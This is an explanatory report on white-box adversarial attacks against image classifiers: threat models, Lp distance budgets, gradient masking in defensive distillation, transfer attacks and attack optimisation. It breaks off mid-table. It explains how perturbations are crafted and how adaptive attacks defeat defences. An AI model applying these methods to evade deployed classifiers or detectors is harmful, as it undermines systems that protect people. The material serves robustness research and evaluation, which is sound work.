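# White-box adversarial attacks and the use of L2 and L-infinity distance to measure imperceptible change

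## What is an adversarial example, and what does a threat model specify?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, usually while a person would still read it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. It typically assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, called white-box access, and limits how far the altered image may be from the original, in the hope that it will look unchanged. Researchers measure this distance as L2 or L-infinity, each of which reduces the differences between pixel values to a single number.

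Researchers had shown by 2004 that linear spam filters have adversarial examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The term first appeared in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed an image classifier's prediction with a perturbation they described as imperceptible. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, coined it. Goodfellow (2018) notes that the field has no standard definition, and he prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by a small change. Work on L2 and L-infinity distance needs the narrower sense, in which the attacker slightly changes an existing input, because the distance is measured from that original.

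### Images, scores and gradients

A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Image files commonly store each brightness as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In this report, x is the whole list and n is its length.

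This research often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes, at 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the layout of each picture as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, so n = 3,072. ImageNet is much larger, with photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually crop these colour photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 150,528.

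A classifier maps this list to one score per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the raw scores, or logits, as Z(x) = (z₁, …, zₘ) for m classes. The softmax function then replaces each zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)). The results are positive and sum to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The model's label for the image, C(x), is the class with the highest value.

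The loss is a number that increases as the output gets more wrong. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss over many labelled images. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which has n entries, one for each number in the image. The attacker can then increase the loss by slightly raising pixel values whose entries are positive and slightly lowering those whose entries are negative.

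### The panda

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph, kept only the sign of each entry, and multiplied the signs by 0.007. Adding the result to the photograph raised values slightly where the gradient was positive and lowered them by the same amount where it was negative. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That left a probability of at most 0.7% for "panda", so the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.9.

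The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows the added pattern by itself. It looks like coloured static, with nothing resembling a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labels it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The pattern works because the effects of its small changes add up. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all the values in the image, of each gradient entry times the change to that value. Giving each change the same sign as its gradient entry makes every term positive, so some 150,000 individually negligible changes all increase the loss.

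Random noise has no such alignment and lowers accuracy far less. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, where 1 is the full range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 lowered accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the panda image by 0.007, which they give as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that step would be 1/255, or about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's input scale was evidently wider. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later note by Goodfellow for a general audience, explains that they altered the 32-bit numbers going into the network, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the picture in print. The two descriptions do not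 quite fit together, since a change of one whole step should move the stored 8-bit value by one. Under either description, the change is at about the limit of what an ordinary image file can record.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. This three-part division comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences. The panda example's implications for a model's security depend on all three parts.

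An attacker may seek any error or a specific one. If y is the correct label, an untargeted attack succeeds when the altered image x′ has C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = t for a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. The panda attack was untargeted because it increased the loss without aiming for the resulting label, "gibbon". Szegedy and colleagues used targeted attacks to alter a series of unrelated photographs until the network AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. In some applications, only one direction of error matters. For example, an attacker may want a malware detector to pass a malicious program but have no interest in making it flag a harmless one.

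The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, its weights and the details of any defence, and so can compute gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs.

Capability is the set of changes open to the attacker. It must be restricted, because otherwise the attacker could flip bits in the stored weights or paint a different object into the picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, and this led the field to bound the distance from the original image as a proxy for visual similarity. Carlini and colleagues write the restriction as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. They argue that a small change under D should not change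 the image's true class, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. There is also an often unstated assumption that the attacker can set each pixel value directly.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model even when its designers do not have security in mind. They say that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, and that without a threat model the claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a team claims that its classifier resists adversarial examples. If the team never specified how large a change counts, it can dismiss any altered image that fools the classifier by saying the change was too large. If the claim covers changes of every size, a critic can refute it by pasting a gibbon over a panda and showing that the label changed.

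Now suppose the team claims that the classifier will label at least 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any perturbation of L2 size 1.5 or less, even when the attacker has full knowledge. One attack that stays within 1.5 and lowers accuracy to 40% would disprove the claim. An attack that needs an L2 distance of 3 would not disprove it, even if the attack kept to a budget in some other norm. Carlini and colleagues consider attacks that exceed the stated limit useful research, because such attacks may show that the defence has little practical value, but don't count them as breaking the defence.

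The argument seems right, but it shows only that a precise claim can be refuted. No number of failed attacks can confirm the claim, because a better attack may exist. The argument also doesn't favour one limit over another. A claim that limits rotation in degrees would be just as falsifiable as one that limits L2 distance, so the choice of L2 and L-infinity needs a separate justification.

### The Lp norms

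Both distances belong to one family. Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation, the list of changes to the n values. For a number p of at least 1, its Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest absolute change dominates the sum, and in the limit the Lp norm equals that change, which gives the L-infinity norm. L0 is the number of nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, but the literature groups it with the Lp norms.

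If a four-pixel greyscale image x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40) is changed to x′ = (0.53, 0.16, 0.80, 0.52), the perturbation is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12).

| Norm | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | three entries differ from zero | 3 |
| L1 | 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 | 0.19 |
| L2 | √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 | 0.13 |
| L-infinity | largest of 0.03, 0.04, 0 and 0.12 | 0.12 |

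Another perturbation can have the same L2 norm as this one but a different L-infinity norm. Changing all four pixels by 0.065 also gives an L2 norm of 0.13, but the L-infinity norm falls to 0.065. Under an L2 budget, an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many, whereas an L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change.

Published figures need care to compare because papers use different pixel scales and formulas. On a scale of 0 to 255, the L-infinity norm above would be 30.6. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by n before taking the root, which gives a typical change per pixel instead of a total. Their average of 0.058 for one small MNIST network therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6.

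### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers still describe these perturbations as imperceptible. For instance, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines them as imperceptible changes that flip a prediction, then constrains them with an Lp norm. But "imperceptible" can express at least three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

"Imperceptible" can mean that nobody could tell the altered image from the original, even with both in view. The altered panda image easily meets this standard. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call such a perturbation indistinguishable in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

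It can also mean that the altered image is unsuspicious, so that someone who saw it without the original would not think anything was wrong. For example, a photograph with slightly warmer colours might differ visibly from the original but still look normal. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, note that attacks on physical objects typically aim for this, and that no universal notion of "unsuspicious" exists. Testing for it requires a different experiment from testing for invisibility, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, asked participants both whether they noticed differences between an original and its altered version and whether they could pick out malicious images with no original to compare. They found that papers proposing attacks rarely measure either.

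Finally, it can mean that the change is label-preserving, so people would still give the image the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST digits by 0.25 per pixel, a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but they point out that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

An invisible change to an ordinary photograph arouses no suspicion and leaves the correct label the same. A visible change can have one of these properties without the other. If an attacker replaces the panda with a genuine photograph of a gibbon, the image arouses no suspicion, but its correct label changes. The speckled MNIST digits keep their correct labels even though they look tampered with.

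Papers differ on which of the three a distance budget is supposed to secure. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bases the restriction to small changes on the usual assumption that people cannot tell the altered image from the original. Carlini and colleagues' justification requires only that the true class stay the same. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) rejects invisibility as part of the definition because it would rule out adversarial examples for people, since changing what a person calls an image changes what that person perceives. Practice had also moved away from invisibility by then. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough to see.

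## What does white-box access give an attacker?

White-box access lets an attacker run a private copy of the model and inspect every calculation in it. In their 2025 taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues also include access to the training data.

The architecture is the sequence of operations that turns an image into scores. With this and the weights, the attacker can reproduce the model's output for any image and calculate gradients. The attacker also knows the preprocessing. Many systems resize, crop or compress a photograph before classifying it, which can destroy part of a perturbation. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites earlier work in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker did not know about it, but gave little protection when the attacker did.

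If the model has a defence, the attacker knows its algorithm and can design an attack against it. The attacker can also try any number of starting points and settings on a private copy of the model, where nobody sees the failures, and then send only an image that already works.

NIST's taxonomy is not quite consistent about whether white-box access includes the training data. It classes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters, but not the training data, as having "gray-box" access, between white-box and black-box. Yet its section on white-box attacks mentions only the architecture and parameters. The difference hardly affects gradient-based attacks, because calculating a gradient takes only the model, the image and a label.

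### Exact and estimated gradients

White-box access's most valuable benefit to an attacker is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Software calculates it by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, known in deep learning as backpropagation. A forward pass runs the image through the model and stores the intermediate results. A backward pass then works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change of successive steps.

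Suppose a toy model has two inputs and calculates u = 2x₁ − 3x₂, and its loss is u². For x = (1, 0.5), the forward pass gives u = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. In the backward pass, the loss changes at a rate of 2u = 1 with respect to u, and u changes at rates of 2 and −3 with respect to the two inputs. The gradient is therefore (1 × 2, 1 × −3) = (2, −3). The backward pass calculates the rate for u only once and uses it for both inputs. Because of this reuse, the method takes little compute even with 150,000 inputs.

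The 2015 survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* explains that one backward pass gives the whole gradient of a loss, whereas "forward mode" needs a separate pass for each input. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the whole gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The main drawback of the backward pass is the memory needed to store intermediate results.

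An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to estimate the gradient. The simplest method, finite differences, changes one input at a time by a small amount h and measures the effect:

(L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here L is the loss, and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In the toy example with h = 0.01, the estimates are 2.04 and −2.91, close to the true values of 2 and −3. This takes three evaluations of the loss, one at x and one for each input. An image with n values takes n + 1 evaluations, which is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. The exact gradient takes about as much computation as five evaluations, so the estimate for the ImageNet photograph takes about 30,000 times as much. An attack may need a new gradient at every step.

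ZOO, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists among the best-known query attacks, estimates gradients by finite differences. Later attacks use fewer queries. NES and SPSA estimate the whole gradient from the loss at randomly chosen points near the image. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so having exact gradients is less of a practical advantage than a comparison with finite differences suggests.

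All of these attacks need the model's scores. If a system returns only a label, the attacker cannot see small changes in the loss. Decision-based attacks work with labels alone by searching along the boundary where the label changes.

### What the attacker still lacks

White-box access lets the attacker read the model but not alter it. NIST treats the ability to change the model's parameters as a separate capability, "model control", alongside control of the training data and of the source code.

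The attacker also cannot predict random numbers that a defence draws each time it runs. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets of this kind, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm but keep the key private. They consider a secret legitimate if the defender can efficiently generate a new one when it leaks and an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Fresh randomness passes both tests, provided that earlier draws don't help predict the next. By contrast, if a defence adds the same secret random vector v to the network's output every time, the attacker can find v with one query. Because the attacker knows the network, they can calculate its ordinary output, Z(x), and subtract it from the observed output, Z(x) + v. A model's weights would also make a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the model and attackers can learn about them through queries.

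A defence can legitimately keep its random numbers secret, but this does not necessarily make a model robust, because the attacker still knows how the numbers are drawn and can average the gradient over many simulated runs. Dong and colleagues tested random self-ensemble, a defence that averages predictions over random noise, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The defended model labelled 86.1% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was about 79% under the NES and SPSA attacks, because the noise disrupts their gradient estimates. A white-box attack that used averaged gradients reduced it to 23.5%.

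### Why evaluators assume full knowledge

The main reason for assuming white-box access is Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptography rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when an adversary knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to black-box threat models too, because they think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. A defence that relies on such secrecy may fail completely once someone discloses or works out how it operates.

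Another reason to test against white-box attackers is that if none of them can succeed within a budget, no black-box attacker can either. Someone with white-box access can ignore the extra information and run any black-box attack on their private copy of the model. But a model that resists everyone who sees only its outputs may still fail against someone who can calculate its gradients.

This reasoning covers every attack that a white-box attacker could run, but an evaluator can run only some of them. Calculating the true robust accuracy is usually intractable. Attacks give only an upper bound on it, and a weak attack gives a bound that is too high. Gradient attacks do not always give the lowest bound. Dong and colleagues tested ADP, a defence that combines several models and encourages them to make different predictions. The best of four white-box attacks left its accuracy at 12.2%, while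 a query attack called NATTACK lowered it to 2.4%. An evaluator with white-box access can run both kinds of attack, but using only gradients would have given an accuracy for ADP about five times as high as the one found with NATTACK.

Full knowledge is also useful when no attacker is expected. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a search that uses the model's internals might find one directly. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the white-box standard is practical because researchers commonly publish their models and defences, so others can test them with full access.

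### How much the access is worth

Djilani and colleagues compared attacks with different levels of access on the same ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. Each attack could change pixel values by at most 4/255, and it succeeded if it changed the model's label. The white-box attack was AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. In a transfer attack, attackers do not query the target. They make adversarial examples using white-box access to another model, the surrogate, and try to fool the target with them.

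LGV, the most successful transfer attack, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 90% of images without white-box access to it. The results were different for models that had been trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training and for Swin-L, a larger model with a stronger version of the defence.

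| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | full model | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | scores from queries | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | labels from queries | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| BASES and TREMBA | surrogates and queries | 2.8–3.6% | about 1.3% |
| Ten transfer attacks | one surrogate | 1.0–2.9% | 0.2–1.1% |

With full access, the attacker therefore succeeded about three times as often as with the best query attack, and at least 15 times as often as with any transfer attack. However, the surrogates used for these results had ordinary training, which put the attacker at a disadvantage. When Djilani and colleagues added a robust surrogate, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, almost half that of AutoAttack. Against the undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage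 points. Without white-box access, an attacker would have to guess whether the target was defended in order to choose a suitable surrogate.

White-box access can have a much smaller advantage over query attacks. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, their best white-box attack on one adversarially trained model reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 48.3%, and their best query attack reduced it to 48.6%. Transfer attacks left it at about 70%. The query attacks were allowed up to 20,000 queries, more than six for each value in a picture. For an ImageNet photograph, the same limit would allow less than one query for every seven values. Image size may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies, though their models and attacks also differed.

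Published transfer rates may overstate how well black-box attacks work. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that many supposedly black-box methods use information such as the target's training data or its number of classes, which inflates their success. In the comparison by Djilani and colleagues, the surrogates and targets were also both trained on ImageNet. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, likewise concludes that earlier evaluations were too optimistic, partly because they neglected robust targets.

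### Transfer in the first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in 2013. They made adversarial examples for one MNIST network, tested them on others, and recorded each network's error rate. The table shows their results for two networks that made no errors on the unaltered training images. Distortion is the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the altered digits | Errors, network with two layers of 100 units | Errors, network with two layers of 200 units | Distortion |
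|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 100% | 6.6% | 0.058 |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | 20.3% | 100% | 0.065 |
| Heavily regularised linear classifier | 48.1% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stronger random noise | 5% | 4.3% | 0.3 |

The two networks differed only in size, but most examples made for one did not fool the other. Both sets of examples still caused more errors than random noise with over four times the distortion. The linear classifier's examples transferred best, but they contained over twice as much distortion, so the comparison does not show that linear classifiers are better surrogates. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which suggested that the errors were not caused by quirks of one training set.

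### Defensive distillation and the missing gradient

An evaluator with full access to a model can still overestimate its robustness. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked defended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and succeeded on every image, whether they measured the perturbation by L0, L2 or L-infinity distance.

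The defence changes the softmax function by dividing each logit by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

The defender trains a first network with a high T, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. A handwritten 7 might receive 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again with the high T, and uses it with T = 1. Defenders hoped these softer labels would prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

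During defensive distillation, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. After training, T is set back to 1, so the softmax no longer scales the larger logits down.

If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than another class's, the softmax gives the other class e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the correct class's probability. If the gap is 500, the fraction is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero.

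The gradient then disappears as well. When logit zᵢ changes, its own probability changes at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the probability of any other class j changes at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. If one probability is exactly 1 and the rest exactly 0, all these rates are zero. The backward pass multiplies them by the rates for earlier layers, so every entry of the input gradient is zero. An attack that relies on this gradient has no direction to follow, so it stops at or near the original image, and the evaluator counts the defence as successful.

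An attacker with white-box access can fix this easily. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack of Szegedy and colleagues worked again if they calculated its objective from the logits, or if they divided the logits by the temperature T before the softmax. Their own attacks also use the logits. In the original tests, success rates fell as T rose, but with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, T had almost no correlation with the average distance of the adversarial examples (−0.05).

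Some attacks failed for reasons other than vanishing gradients. One version of JSMA, an attack that picks out a few pixels to change, already used the logits and still failed. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, even those of classes with almost no probability, and the larger logits made this flaw worse. The one-step method behind the panda image also kept failing after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

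They also broke the defence by transfer. They made examples that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified with high confidence, and at the highest confidence setting they tried, all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. This attack did not use the distilled network's gradients, so it was separate evidence that the defence had not removed the adversarial examples.

### Why adaptive attacks became the standard

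Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, also relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks got around them. A later study examined thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke them all. Schwinn and colleagues note that evaluators often exposed such failures with standard methods that already existed when the defence came out.

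An adaptive attack is designed around the details of the defence. If random noise scrambles the gradient, the attacker averages it over many runs. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, the attacker can keep that step in the forward pass and use a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Tests with non-adaptive attacks show only that the defence stops attacks built for other models. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use, and see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know the defence exists.

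Evaluators can also look for signs of masking. Giving an attack more computing time should never make it less successful, and an attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the whole picture. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty. Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress and reconstruct images, found this pattern in the Hyperprior model, which resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used approximated gradients. Another compression model, designed to produce realistic images, kept much of its robustness. Attacks using its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, which suggests that masking was not the cause.

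Masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary models trained on voting data. The models often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1, and rounding reduced the gradient to zero, much as in defensive distillation. A modified loss solved the problem. Even with full access to the model, an evaluator's attack can follow the wrong gradient if the software calculates it incorrectly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes this error in evaluations of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The software miscalculated the gradients through the generator.

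## How is the attack written as an optimisation problem?

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate how any small change to an image affects the model's output, but must still decide which change to look for. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem, which means minimising or maximising a quantity subject to constraints, and they use two standard forms. In the minimum-distance form, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. In the maximum-loss form, the attacker sets a limit on the perturbation's size and looks for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most.

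### The minimum-distance form

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The attacker wants the smallest change to the original that produces a valid image the model misclassifies. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues measured the change by L2 distance and required the model to assign the changed image to a target class t, written C(x + δ) = t. Carlini and Wagner kept the target class but allowed L0, L2 or L-infinity distance. An untargeted attacker can solve the targeted problem for every wrong class and keep the closest result.

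The second constraint rules out impossible images, such as one with a pixel darker than black, but still allows values that an 8-bit file cannot store. Carlini and Wagner treat brightness as continuous when solving the problem, then round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels. Rounding rarely matters when an attack changes each pixel by 0.1, but their perturbations are small enough for rounding to weaken the attack. If necessary, they restore its strength by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

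The misclassification constraint makes the problem hard because a model's label stays the same across a whole region of images and then jumps, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target class, and adjusted the weight until the result had the target label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the result is an approximation.

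### The maximum-loss form

Here the attacker chooses the budget ε first and solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this problem inside a larger one. If θ stands for the model's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations, they want to

minimise over θ the average over images of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

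The inner maximisation is the attack on a given network. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to make the worst losses small.

Bounding the distance is an older idea. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) minimised a detector's "malicious" score for a harmful file while keeping the altered file within a maximum distance of the original. They considered an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary, but noted that a defender could stop it by slightly moving the threshold. An attack that makes the detector confidently wrong is more likely to survive such a change. This is useful against a live system, but matters less to an evaluator measuring one fixed model.

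The names for these attacks vary. *AttackBench* (2024) calls the first form "minimum-norm" and the second "fixed-budget". *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls attacks of the second form "maximum-confidence", whereas *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence". Both terms describe the same attacks, since confidence in a wrong label rises as confidence in the correct one falls.

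The minimum-distance form minimises distance, and the maximum-loss form puts an upper limit on it. An attacker who maximised distance instead would get the most altered image that the model misclassifies. The valid image farthest from a photograph in L2 distance has every value pushed to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the original, so it looks like a harsh photographic negative. If the model misclassified that image, it would be the solution, even though the change would be obvious. Maximum-loss attacks do typically reach their distance limit, as Antoniou and colleagues note, but this is because a larger change usually allows a higher loss.

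### The smallest distance that causes an error

Let ρ(x) be the smallest distance that causes misclassification, which is the value that a perfect solution of the minimum-distance form would reach. If the model already misclassifies the unaltered image, ρ(x) = 0. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines nearly the same quantity and calls it the robustness of the classifier at x. Its definition requires a change from the model's original label, whether or not that label was correct, so an image that the model already misclassifies has a positive distance.

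Because ρ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, an ideal attack with budget ε succeeds exactly when ρ(x) ≤ ε. The robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of images with ρ(x) > ε, which is the definition used in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). A real attack may find only a perturbation larger than ρ(x), so the accuracy calculated from its results is an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

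Even for an excellent classifier, ρ(x) has an upper limit. If the classifier correctly labels another image whose label differs from that of x, then replacing x with that image counts as misclassification, so ρ(x) cannot exceed the distance between the two images. Carlini and colleagues point out that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, and conclude that nobody can credibly claim a higher median robustness than that.

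After one run of a minimum-distance attack, an evaluator can calculate the model's accuracy at any budget from the distances. With a maximum-loss attack, the evaluator must run it again for each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each image. But the minimum-distance problem is harder to solve, according to *AttackBench*, because the attack has to both find an adversarial example and minimise its perturbation.

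### What an average and a percentage leave out

Researchers often report the mean or median distance for the minimum-distance form, and the robust accuracy at one budget for the maximum-loss form. Suppose model A has ρ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 on five images, while model B has 0.6 on every image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean smallest distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median smallest distance | 0.4 | 0.6 |
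| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.7 | 20% | 0% |

The mean distance doesn't show how the distances are spread. A single image accounts for over half of model A's total, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could still fool the model on three of the five images. Robust accuracy depends on whether each image's distance exceeds the budget, not by how much, so model A would still score 40% at 0.5 if its two most robust images had distances of only 0.51. The choice of budget also affects which model looks better, since B has higher robust accuracy at 0.5 and A has higher robust accuracy at 0.7.

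Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues drew such curves for 30 defended models and found that rankings depended heavily on the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the rankings as the budget varied. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. However, they saw only one pair of L-infinity curves cross above the usual budget, so most of the ImageNet changes presumably happened at smaller budgets.

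Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a budget. Their score is the area under this curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best defence on each image. But the area under the curve equals the smallest distance averaged over the images. For model A, accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 0.1, then 80% up to 0.2, 60% up to 0.4, 40% up to 0.6 and 20% up to 1.7. The area is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.6. Models A and B would therefore tie in this ranking, although they fail at very different budgets.

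### Why a higher loss only approximates an error

An attacker who wants a model to misclassify an input would ideally maximise the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. This loss is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the input. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, or surrogate, usually cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the predicted label also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose class 1 is correct and an attacker can produce either of two altered images within the budget.

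| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | correct |
| Second image | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.80 | wrong |

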